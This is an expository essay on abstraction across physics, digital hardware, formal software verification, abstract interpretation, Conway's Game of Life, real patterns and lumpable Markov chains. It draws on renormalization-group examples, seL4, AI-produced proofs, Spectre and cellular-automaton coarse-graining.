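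The Migdal–Kadanoff rule is a crude truncation that fits on one line. It removes every other row and column of the square grid, so that one removed spin lies between each pair of surviving neighbours. The bonds that would complicate the sum are moved onto the lines between survivors, which doubles the strength of those lines to 2K. Summing over the two directions of the spin in the middle gives e^(4K) + e^(−4K) if the survivors agree and 2 if they disagree. Agreement is therefore favoured by a factor of cosh(4K). A direct coupling K' would favour it by e^(2K'), and setting the two equal gives

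K' = ½ ln cosh(4K).

One value of K between zero and infinity reproduces itself, K = 0.3047. Starting just below or just above this fixed point leads to very different places:

| Rounds | Spacing of remaining spins | K, starting from 0.30 | K, starting from 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.096 | 0.745 |
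| 10 | 1,024 | 0.005 | 1.943 |

In the left-hand column of couplings, spins about a thousand steps apart are almost uncorrelated, so the material has no overall magnetisation. In the right-hand column, they are strongly aligned. The grid looks the same at every scale only at the fixed point, which therefore marks the critical temperature.

MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation*, another set of lecture notes, compares the rule with the exact solution of the two-dimensional model. The true critical coupling is 0.4407, so the rule's value is about 30% too low. Near the fixed point, a small difference in K grows by a factor of 1.68 per round, when it should double. SLAC's notes show that if the grid is thinned in infinitely small steps, the fixed point matches the true coupling exactly, but the growth rate is still about a quarter too low. The rule is less accurate in three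 dimensions, and according to the MIT notes, there is no known systematic way to improve it. It is useful for showing how the method works, but not for making precise predictions.

### What grows and what dies away

The exponents come from the growth rates. Suppose doubling the scale multiplies a parameter by 2^y. Parameters with a positive y are called relevant, and those with a negative y irrelevant. Qian, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Ising models on the hydrogen peroxide and other lattices*, estimated y for several parameters in three dimensions by simulating six models in which each spin interacts with between 3 and 32 others. They found y = 1.58693 for the distance from the critical temperature, so this distance triples with every doubling of scale. For an applied magnetic field, y is 2.48178. The irrelevant parameter that shrinks most slowly has y = −0.821 and loses 43% of its size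 with every doubling. The exponent β is (3 − 2.48178)/1.58693, or 0.3266.

All six models gave the same exponents within the errors, but their critical couplings differ. The critical coupling is about 0.574 on the lattice with three neighbours and 0.222 on the cubic lattice with six. The structure of the lattice affects where a model starts, and so how strong the coupling must be to make it critical. Every critical model in the group still ends up at the same fixed point, so the growth rates there are the same for all of them. Physicists call this universality, and systems that share a fixed point form a universality class.

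The three ways of computing the exponents don't agree perfectly. The temperature exponent from Qian and colleagues is lower than that from Chang and colleagues by about five times Qian's stated error margin, so at least one of the two teams' margins is probably too small. Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues (2026), in *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model*, also report a slight but systematic discrepancy between their renormalization-group series and the values from Chang's method. Qian's and Chang's values for β differ by only about four parts in ten thousand.

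For systems with short-range forces, the class depends on the dimension of space and on the number of components of whatever orders at the transition. A fluid's density has one component, like a spin that points up or down. Spins that can turn in any direction have three, and for these Levelt Sengers and colleagues give β as 0.365. The summary for a fluid near its critical point therefore consists of its class, its distance from criticality in temperature and in one other variable such as pressure, and two scale factors that must be measured for each substance. Once scaled by these factors, data for xenon, carbon dioxide, water and two isotopes of helium all fall on one curve. The critical temperature differs between substances, from about 17 °C for xenon to 374 °C for water, and the theory of the fixed point can't predict it.

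The irrelevant parameters also explain the old value of 0.35. They never vanish completely, and the further a fluid is from Tc, the fewer times it can be rescaled before its correlation length runs out. By Qian's figures, the leading correction is about 25 times larger at 5% from the critical temperature than at 0.01%. The universal exponent is therefore less reliable at 5%, where much of the fluid's detail still affects its behavior.

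A parameter can be small and still relevant. For example, the spins in a magnet may be free to point in any direction but have slightly lower energy along one axis. Some way from its critical point, the magnet behaves like one with three components. Closer in, the effect of the energy difference grows over more rounds of coarse-graining, and the magnet switches to the exponents of the Ising class. A model that leaves out the energy difference would therefore be accurate farther from the critical point but give the wrong exponents close to it.

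### Does irrelevance explain?

Philosophers agree that the Ising model predicts how xenon behaves near its critical point, but they disagree about why such a crude model counts as explaining it. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, deny that the model explains this behavior by sharing certain features with xenon. In their view, the explanation is an account of why a whole class of systems must behave alike. The renormalization group provides that account by showing that the details that distinguish these systems are irrelevant. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* applies the idea more widely, arguing that scientists often look for a simple model in the same universality class as their target rather than one that shares its mechanism.

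Marc Lange objects that belonging to the same class is a symmetric relation, so if it lets the Ising model explain xenon, it should also let xenon explain the Ising model, which nobody believes. He also suspects that the account reduces to the view it was meant to replace, since the systems in a class share features such as their dimension and the short range of their forces. Rodriguez (2021) reviews the exchange and attributes what is distinctive about the explanation to a combination of physical and formal analogies.

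Michael Strevens's theory of explanation makes the Ising model seem less unusual. He starts with a full causal account of an event and removes or blurs every detail he can while still being able to derive the event. A good explanation contains only what remains, the difference-makers. An explanation of the exponent β therefore omits the shape of a xenon atom but includes the dimension of space. On this view, the renormalization group is a powerful way to find which facts make a difference, and it doesn't require a new kind of explanation.

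Talk of "irrelevant details" tends to hide that a detail may be irrelevant only when other variables are held fixed. James Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. One set of variables is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome, given another set, if changing the first makes no difference once interventions have fixed the second. This is the interventional counterpart of sufficiency. For example, strengthening the attraction between a fluid's molecules at a fixed temperature may change the fluid's behaviour completely, because it changes Tc. The strength of the attraction stops mattering only if one also adjusts the temperature to keep the distance from Tc the same.

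Lange seems right that shared features are part of the explanation, since changing the dimension changes the exponents. But a list of shared features doesn't show that everything else can be ignored, and anyone who wants to rely on a model needs to know that. Batterman and Rice are right to emphasize the need to show it. Their account is hard to apply, though, where no one can carry out the calculation and a system's class has to be inferred from the behaviour the class was supposed to explain.

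Self-propelled particles, which use up energy and never settle into equilibrium, are a case of this kind. They can separate into dense and thin regions much as a fluid does. The simulations in *Critical Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Three Dimensions is Consistent with Ising Universality* (2025) gave values of β close to the Ising value of 0.326. An equally reasonable alternative measure of the distance from the critical point gave 0.369, with an error of 0.011. The paper calls this consistent with the Ising value, although the gap is nearly four times the error. Earlier simulations in two dimensions had found a β clearly different from the Ising value for two dimensions.

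### Stiff and sloppy parameters

Most sciences have no renormalization group, yet their models often make good predictions even though many of their parameters are poorly known. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, argue that the reason is similar. They measure how easily one could tell from the observations that a parameter had changed slightly. The tool for this is the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are

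g_μν = −sum over observations x of P(x) × ∂² log P(x)/∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν,

where the θ's are the parameters. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the observations depend on that combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff and those with small ones sloppy.

In the simplest example, a particle hops along a line, and a separate parameter sets the probability of each hop length. Every parameter matters equally after a single hop, but after many hops the observations depend mainly on the average drift and the rate of spreading, and finer features of the hops become increasingly hard to detect.

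For example, one particle stays put half the time and otherwise moves one step left or right. Another stays put 11 times in 16, moves one step 4 times in 16 and moves two steps once in 16. Both spread at the same rate. After one turn, their chances of being at the starting point are 50% and 69%. After a hundred turns, the chances are 5.63% and 5.66%, so telling the particles apart at that point would take a very large amount of data.

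Machta and colleagues then took a two-dimensional Ising model with 13 parameters and observed fewer and fewer of its spins. Two combinations of parameters stayed about as easy to measure as before. They correspond to the distance from the critical temperature and the applied field, the two relevant parameters of the renormalization group. The other combinations became steadily harder to measure. Models of radioactive decay, of a signalling pathway in cells and of a small neural network also have eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten. If a combination's eigenvalue is 10^10 times smaller than the largest, measuring it as precisely as the combination with the largest eigenvalue would take 10^10 times as much data.

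The renormalization group discards spins as well as parameters. *Invariance before structure* (2026), which applies both ideas to learning systems, distinguishes compression of states from compression of parameters. In the first, a coarse description of a system predicts its future better than its microscopic parts do. In the second, large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of parameters. A sloppy model may still need every one of its variables to describe the system's state at a given moment, even though it doesn't need precise values for all its constants.

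Sloppiness also depends on the queries. Machta and colleagues point out that a hierarchy need not appear if experimenters design each measurement to isolate one parameter. The matrix also describes only small changes around particular parameter values. A cell biologist might find that a reaction rate can vary by half without visibly affecting a signal, but the signal might still change if a drug blocked the reaction altogether.

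## A processor described by zeros, ones and instructions

Engineers choose in advance which details of a processor to ignore, whereas physicists have to discover which details of a gas or a magnet they can ignore. The engineers then build circuits in which the ignored details make almost no difference. A wire in a chip can carry any voltage within a range, and the voltage varies with temperature, from chip to chip and with the activity of neighbouring wires. The high-level model keeps only one bit for each wire, a 0 or a 1. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and one wrong bit can ruin a calculation, so this summary has to be far more reliable than most.

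### Outputs cleaner than inputs

*The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, begins with a design that fails because it sends a picture through a chain of circuits as a voltage between 0 V for black and 1 V for white. Each circuit copies or inverts the voltage and adds a small error. Later circuits cannot remove the error, because a slightly wrong voltage is also the correct voltage for a slightly different picture. If each circuit adds an independent error of about 0.01 V, the total is typically 0.1 V after 100 circuits and 1 V, as large as the whole range, after 10,000.

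Digital circuits avoid this by giving a meaning to only two ranges of voltage, with a gap between them that engineers call the forbidden zone. Outputs also have to meet a stricter standard than inputs. The classic figures come from TTL (transistor–transistor logic), a family of chips in wide use from the 1960s to the 1980s:

| | Voltage for 0 | Voltage for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What a gate may put out | at most 0.4 V | at least 2.4 V |
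| What a gate must recognise | up to 0.8 V | from 2.0 V |

The two rows differ by 0.4 V on each side, a gap engineers call the noise margin. Suppose a gate puts out 0.4 V and the wire picks up another 0.3 V of interference. The next gate receives 0.7 V, which still counts as 0. If this gate is a buffer, which repeats its input, it puts out at most 0.4 V again, so the error does not grow, even after 10,000 buffers. With 0.5 V of interference, the input would be 0.9 V, which is no longer guaranteed to count as 0.

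These figures limit which components can serve as a gate. As a buffer's input rises from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, its output must rise by at least 2.0 V, so the gate must amplify changes in that range by a factor of about 1.7 on average. Within the valid ranges it reduces differences, so inputs of 0 V and 0.8 V give outputs no more than 0.4 V apart. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, linear components such as resistors and capacitors cannot do both on their own, because they amplify by the same factor at every voltage.

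In Wentworth's account of abstraction, noise destroys fine detail as information travels. In a chip, the gates remove that detail before noise can build up. The bit therefore captures everything about a valid voltage that matters for predicting later bits. This also holds for interventions. If an engineer forces an input to 0.1 V or 0.7 V, which both represent the same bit, the gates downstream settle to the same bits either way.

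### From gates to programs

The voltage limits belong to a set of requirements that MIT OpenCourseWare calls the static discipline. Each device must also have a table that gives its output for every combination of input bits, and an upper limit on how long the output takes to settle. If engineers connect such devices without any loops, the whole system meets the same requirements. For any combination of input bits, an engineer can start at the system's inputs and look up each device's output in turn, using earlier outputs as inputs to later devices. Without loops, this reaches every device once, so the results can be collected into a table for the whole system. The system settles within the sum of the limits along its slowest path. If that path has 20 gates and each needs at most 50 picoseconds, the output is ready within a nanosecond.

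The argument works for a system of any size, so designers can ignore voltages. A handful of gates can add two bits and a carry, and 64 copies of that circuit chained together can add two 64-bit numbers. Registers, which do contain loops and have their own timing rules, hold the results between clock ticks.

The next layer up is the instruction set, the published list of what a processor can do. Its summary of the machine consists of the contents of the registers and memory and the address of the next instruction. In RISC-V, an open instruction set, one instruction adds the numbers in two registers and puts the sum in a third. The instruction set doesn't prescribe how the circuits perform the addition. IBM took advantage of this freedom in 1964 with the System/360, a family of computers that had different circuits and speeds but could run the same programs. A compiler then translates programs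 from a language such as C into instructions, so most programmers never deal with registers. (When a physical system counts as running a program at all is a further question, which becomes pressing for trained neural networks.)

The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in 2002 that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". One of his examples was a program that goes through a large table of numbers. The result is the same whether it goes by rows or by columns, but one order can be much slower because of how the machine fetches data from memory.

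Leaks in an abstraction can affect results as well as speed. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle, at position (low + high)/2. In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley presented a version with a proof that it was correct. The proof treated positions as ordinary whole numbers, but a signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low + high is larger than that, the sum typically wraps round to a negative number. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that his own version, in Java's standard library, had contained the same bug for about nine years. The bug appears only in lists with around a billion entries or more, which few people had when Bentley wrote the book.

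### What a proof about software covers

A test shows what a program does on one input, whereas a proof covers every input that meets stated conditions. In a machine-checked proof, software such as Rocq or Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the checker, the statement of the theorem and the model of the computer, but does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

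The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort of verifying it at 20 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The main theorem, completed in 2009, relates the C code to a more abstract specification. For example, the tasks waiting for the processor form a plain list in the specification, while in the C code they are records scattered through memory, each containing the address of the next. The proof defines which list each arrangement of records represents, then shows that every step of the code changes the list in a way the specification allows. Robertson's test for coarse-graining a gas similarly requires that following the detail and then summarising agree with working from the summary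 throughout. For seL4 the agreement is exact and covers every state the kernel can reach.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, several hundred lines of assembly code, the code that starts the machine and the hardware were all correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled instructions matched the C code. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a proof written directly about compiled code never has to trust the compiler. Both approaches still make assumptions about the hardware, because they use a mathematical model of a processor, and their results apply to a real chip only if the chip behaves like the model.

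AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each entry point, that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Claude also patched bugs it found.

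The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is some 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, and the work took a few weeks. Nobody will read it all, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that an AI model's mistakes don't matter here because the checker rejects any invalid proof. People still need to examine what the theorems state and assume, which can be a small part of the whole. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The roughly 6.5 million lines of proof rest on some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that the reader has to trust.

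Claude's theorem doesn't rule out every bug in these libraries, because a program that exits normally can still give a wrong answer. An image library could return a garbled picture on every input and still satisfy the theorem, unless the original fuzz test checked the picture. The model also describes a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, so the theorem doesn't cover the same library compiled for x86 processors, which Leip notes are much more widely used. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program runs) or abnormal hardware.

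A specification may be wrong, and a proof can't reveal this. The same project produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To check whether it behaves like Python's standard implementation, the developers had to run both. OpenNET reports that they agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and that the remaining differences were known edge cases.

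Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to construct, the difficulty shifts to specifications, models and assumptions. Experience with lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, supports this argument. Intensive testing afterwards found two bugs. One could make the program unavailable to users, and no specification ruled it out. The other was a memory error in the C++ runtime, the supporting software that the proofs assumed was correct.

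### Where the hardware departs from the model

A valid output requires a valid input, and designers can't ensure that signals from outside the chip are valid at every tick of the clock. A user may press a key just as a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit at each tick, is sampling the signal. The flip-flop can then start out between 0 and 1. Its amplification drives it towards one or the other, but there has to be a balance point between them, and a flip-flop that starts very close to this point may stay near it for some time. Engineers call this metastability.

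The distance from the balance point grows in proportion to e^(t/τ), where τ is a time constant of the circuit. The proportion of cases still undecided after a waiting time t therefore falls as e^(−t/τ), which gives

failures per second = T_w × f_c × f_d × e^(−t/τ).

Here f_c is how many times the clock ticks per second, f_d is how many times the incoming signal changes per second, and T_w is the width of the dangerous window around each tick. Suppose T_w and τ are both 20 picoseconds, the clock ticks a billion times a second and the signal changes 100 million times a second. The circuit then fails about once every ten hours if the rest of it uses the bit after half a nanosecond, and about once in 80 million years if it waits a full nanosecond.

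When a flip-flop's output voltage is between the levels for zero and one, the question of which bit it holds has no reliable answer, and two gates that receive that voltage may even respond as if it were different bits. Questions about circuits that share one clock can still be answered reliably, because the designer can make sure that every signal settles in time. The failure rate is also predictable, so engineers can make it as low as they like, though not zero, by waiting longer.

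Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the system has to restore it many times a second. As manufacturers packed memory cells more closely together, the cells began to disturb one another. Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that heavy use of one row of cells could change bits in nearby rows, an effect engineers call Rowhammer. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

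The instruction-set model can wrongly predict that a memory location still holds what the program last stored there, because it doesn't record that two locations unrelated in the program may be neighbours in the silicon. Under ordinary workloads the prediction is still almost always right, because the system restores the charge before many small disturbances can accumulate. Predictions about arithmetic within the processor's registers also stay reliable. But a 2020 study by Jeremie Kim and colleagues found that newer chips needed fewer disturbances before a bit changed, so an abstraction that was reliable on one generation of hardware can become less reliable on the next, even though the instruction set is the same.

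Spectre, a vulnerability that researchers disclosed in January 2018, can leak data even when every bit is correct. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and leaves the registers and memory as the instruction set requires. But the discarded work may have changed what is in the cache, a small, fast memory. Reading data from the cache takes a few nanoseconds, compared with about a hundred from main memory, and a program can use these timing differences to infer data it has no permission to read.

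Despite Spectre, the instruction-level model still reliably predicts what a program computes, but not whether one program can find out another's data. To prove secrecy, one compares two runs that differ only in the secret and shows that an observer can't tell them apart. The result depends on what the observer can measure. Two runs may agree in every register and memory location open to the observer and still take different amounts of time, so a processor can implement its instruction set perfectly and still leak secrets. The seL4 project states in its list of assumptions that its secrecy theorem covers only the channels in the hardware model, which leaves out timing.

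### Safe verdicts and false alarms

Proofs like the one for seL4 need a detailed specification, which most programs lack. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, can check simpler properties automatically, such as whether a program ever divides by zero. An analyser works through the program with a summary of many inputs at once, such as an interval that contains all the possible values of a variable.

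The summary may include values that never occur, but it must not leave out any that do. If γ(a) is the set of values that a summary a allows, and F is the analyser's version of a program step f, then

f(x) must be in γ(F(a)) for every x in γ(a).

An analysis that meets this condition is sound. If its model of the computer is right, a result of "safe" is never wrong, but an alarm may be false.

The rule for subtracting intervals is [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. Suppose a program computes y = x − x, with x somewhere in [0, 10]. The rule gives

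[0, 10] − [0, 10] = [−10, 10],

although y is always 0. The intervals record the range of each operand but not the fact that both are the same number, so the analyser has to allow for 0 − 10 and 10 − 0. If the program then divides 100 by y + 11, the analyser places the divisor between 1 and 21 and correctly declares the division safe. If it divides by y + 3, the analyser places the divisor between −7 and 13 and raises an alarm, even though the divisor is always 3.

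The interval gives far too little information to predict y, but it is still useful to someone who needs a guarantee, because it errs only on the side of caution. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. An automatic analyser must therefore sometimes raise false alarms, miss errors or fail to finish, and the Cousots' method allows false alarms.

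Loops need an extra step, because an analyser that followed every round might never finish. For example, a counter might start at 0 and go up by 1 as long as it is below 1,000. The first few rounds give the intervals [0, 0], [0, 1] and [0, 2]. The analyser then jumps to [0, ∞), which covers all later rounds. The Cousots called this jump widening. The analyser then uses the loop's condition to tighten the result, and finds that the counter is between 0 and 999 inside the loop and exactly 1,000 afterwards.

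Patrick Cousot and colleagues at the École normale supérieure in Paris developed the analyser Astrée for flight-control software. Astrée checks for run-time errors such as division by zero, access outside the bounds of an array and arithmetic overflow, the kind of error that led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. In November 2003 it analysed the primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. It raised no false alarms and proved that the program had no run-time errors. The team then extended it to the software of the A380. These results don't show whether the control laws fly the aircraft well.

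Reducing the false alarms took better summaries. On an earlier program of about 75,000 lines, the team's first analyser had raised some 1,200, and they brought the number down to 11. Some of the trouble came from digital filters, which smooth a sensor reading x by combining it with their own previous outputs, as in

y_n = 1.5 × y_(n−1) − 0.7 × y_(n−2) + x_n.

If the last two outputs were between −1 and 1 and no new input arrives, the interval bound on the next output is 2.2, the bound on the one after that is 4.0, and the bounds keep growing, although the real output dies away. Intervals don't record how successive outputs are related, so the team added a summary that does, an ellipse around the possible pairs of successive outputs. The ellipse does not grow from step to step.

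Researchers now use the same approach to verify neural networks. In 2018, Timon Gehr and colleagues used a system called AI² to pass a whole set of images through a classifier at once, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the classifier labels every image in the set correctly. Another common test case is ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its specifications concern flight situations, such as what the network may advise when another aircraft is far away.

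The problem with x − x is severe in neural networks, because the neurons in a layer all depend on the same inputs. Suppose one neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same with −x, and the network adds the two. For x between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], so intervals put the sum in [0, 2]. But the sum is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. Handling positive and negative x separately tightens the bound to [0, 1], because one neuron outputs 0 in each case. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the main international competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2024, combines this kind of splitting with tighter bounds than plain intervals give. Each neuron it splits can double the number of cases, so the added precision takes more computing time.

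Even a sound method can wrongly certify a system as safe if its model of arithmetic is wrong. Many network verifiers treat calculations as exact, but hardware rounds each result. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that a network misclassified because of rounding, although a verifier had certified that no such images existed. Astrée, by contrast, includes rounding errors in its bounds.

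## Gliders in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970, and its lowest-level laws are completely known. A proof about software can mislead if the real chip behaves differently from its model, but Life has no such gap. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At the next step, a cell will be live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live now, stay as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise be dead.

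Five live cells arranged as in step 0 below form a glider:

```
.O..    ....    ....    ....    ....
..O.    O.O.    ..O.    .O..    ..O.
OOO.    .OO.    O.O.    ..OO    ...O
....    .O..    .OO.    .OO.    .OOO
step 0  step 1  step 2  step 3  step 4
```

Every four steps, the glider returns to the same shape, one cell lower and one cell to the right. After 1,000 steps it will therefore be 1,000/4 = 250 cells lower and 250 to the right. Applying the rule to the glider and the cells around it would give the same answer, but would take about 25,000 cell updates.

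This forecast assumes that no other live cells are in the glider's way. If the cell in the bottom right corner of the first picture were also live, the next step would have seven live cells, which would not form a glider. To find out what happens after that, one generally has to apply the rule step by step.

Nothing in Life can spread faster than one cell per step, so we can know for certain that a glider's path is clear. The state of the glider's destination after 1,000 steps depends only on the cells that start within 1,000 cells of it, a square of about four million cells. If that square contains only the glider, the forecast is certain to be correct, and the glider's position, direction and stage in its four-step cycle are a sufficient summary of the whole square.

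The high-level model can also include some collisions. One small pattern, called an eater, destroys a glider that runs into it in the right way and repairs itself within four steps. Someone who knows this can predict the outcome without looking at individual cells, unless something else interferes.

### Patterns worth betting on

Strictly speaking, nothing moves in Life, since the cells only switch on and off. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether gliders are nevertheless real, as a step towards asking the same about people's beliefs. He argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has found that description.

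He illustrates this with pictures of 900 dots, printed as black and white bars with some of the dots flipped at random. A list of all the dots takes 900 bits. A description can be shorter if it names the bars and lists the exceptions. If the noise flips 1% of the dots, the exceptions take about 73 bits on average. If it flips 25%, they take about 730. At 50%, nothing is left of the pattern, and the exceptions take 900 bits, as many as the full list.

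Dennett also counts a pattern as real even if predictions based on it are sometimes wrong. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, and each bet wins or loses one dollar. Jones then makes 50 cents per bet on average and Brown 90 cents. If Jones's pattern is so easy to use that he can place twice as many bets, he earns more than Brown. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that people form their internal models of the world in a similar way, by extracting real patterns from what they sense.

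Predicting from a higher-level description can take far less computation. Life can contain a general-purpose computer, and Dennett cites an estimate of about 10^13 cells for a self-reproducing version. If such a machine were playing chess, an observer who knew this could predict its next output by looking for a good move. The prediction would fail if the program played badly or if debris broke the machine, but simulating the machine cell by cell would mean updating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps.

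More controversially, Dennett holds that two rival patterns in the same data can be equally real. Two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same woman and have predicted her actions equally well, yet disagree about one momentous decision. Whichever observer is wrong can explain the error as noise, as the other has done on different occasions. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

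The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, even if attributing beliefs to people predicts their behavior well. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce an orderly pattern even if none of them contains it. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something more accurate. Dennett grants that a more detailed description would explain more of the noise, but doubts that it would be worth the extra work.

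A more serious difficulty is that patterns are easy to find. James McAllister, responding to a similar view held by James Bogen and James Woodward, asked how one can tell which of the many patterns in a data set are evidence of something in the world. A short description may capture only an accident of the sample. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) therefore accepts compression as necessary but also requires the pattern to persist in new data from the same system.

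Life also shows that the length of a description is a poor measure on its own. A film of 1,000 steps on a grid of 300 by 300 cells contains 90 million bits. But the first frame, which takes 90,000 bits, and the rule, which takes a sentence or two, determine every later frame. Any such film can therefore be described this briefly, even one of a meaningless jumble. Describing a pattern as a glider also saves the computation needed to run the rule.

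James Ladyman and Don Ross address both problems in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data it was found in. They also measure the computation needed to recover the data from a compact description, and exclude a pattern if another real pattern yields the same information with less computation. The combination of a glider and a coin in someone's pocket is therefore not a real pattern, because treating the two separately predicts just as much. They intend these conditions to hold regardless of what observers find useful, which makes their view more firmly realist than Dennett's.

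Their version seems better suited to judging abstractions because it covers new cases. Jones's and Brown's patterns can both pass, because Jones's takes less computation and Brown's gives more information. But this version is hard to apply in full, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of a set of data. One can show that a pattern saves work by using it, but usually can't show that no better pattern exists.

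### Groups that predict groups

For some systems, one can check exactly whether a summary predicts its own future. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose that we sort its states into groups and record only which group it is in. The chain is lumpable if any two states in the same group have the same chance of moving to each other group. In symbols, for all states x and y in one group and every group B,

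sum over z in B of P(x → z) = sum over z in B of P(y → z).

For example, a cat might spend each hour in the hall, the kitchen or an upstairs bedroom. Its owner records only whether it is upstairs or downstairs. The table gives the chances for the next hour in two versions of the example, which differ only in how the cat behaves in the kitchen:

| Cat is now in | Hall next | Kitchen next | Bedroom next |
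|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bedroom | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen, version 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen, version 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In version 1, a cat downstairs has a 30% chance of going up, whichever room it is in. The owner can forecast from the record as well as someone who follows the cat around. In version 2, the chance is 30% from the hall but only 10% from the kitchen. A cat that has just come down is probably in the hall, so its chance of going straight back up is 26%. If it stays down for an hour, it is more likely to be in the kitchen, and the chance falls to 19%. Knowing only that the cat is downstairs no longer gives the owner all the relevant information, so looking back over the record would improve the forecast.

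*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states the general result, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved. The grouped system is a Markov chain from every possible starting point if and only if the groups pass this test. (For an agent choosing actions, a similar test also compares the expected rewards of the states it merges.)

### Shortcuts for rules without shortcuts

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for exact groupings in cellular automata simpler than Life. An elementary cellular automaton is a single row of black or white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

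Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and tried to replace each block with a single cell. If P is the summary, A the original rule and B a simpler one, they required

P(N steps of A from x) = one step of B from P(x)

for every starting row x. These are the two routes that Robertson compares for a gas, but here they have to agree exactly.

Rule 146 passes this test, although its detailed behaviour looks random. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Three black cells in a row can therefore arise only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. If we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all its cells are black, a block will be black in three steps' time exactly when it and the blocks on either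 side are black now. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends until they disappear. Changing a cell without changing the colour of its block can alter the pattern of cells over an ever wider area, but it never affects the forecast for the blocks.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found an exact coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. They suspected that a bigger search would succeed with these too. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended part of the search to blocks of seven cells. At that size there are about 3 × 10^38 ways to turn a block into a black or white cell, so they used an algorithm that discards a whole family of candidates as soon as one condition fails. They found 56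 more links between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 exceptions. Their result doesn't rule out success with larger blocks.

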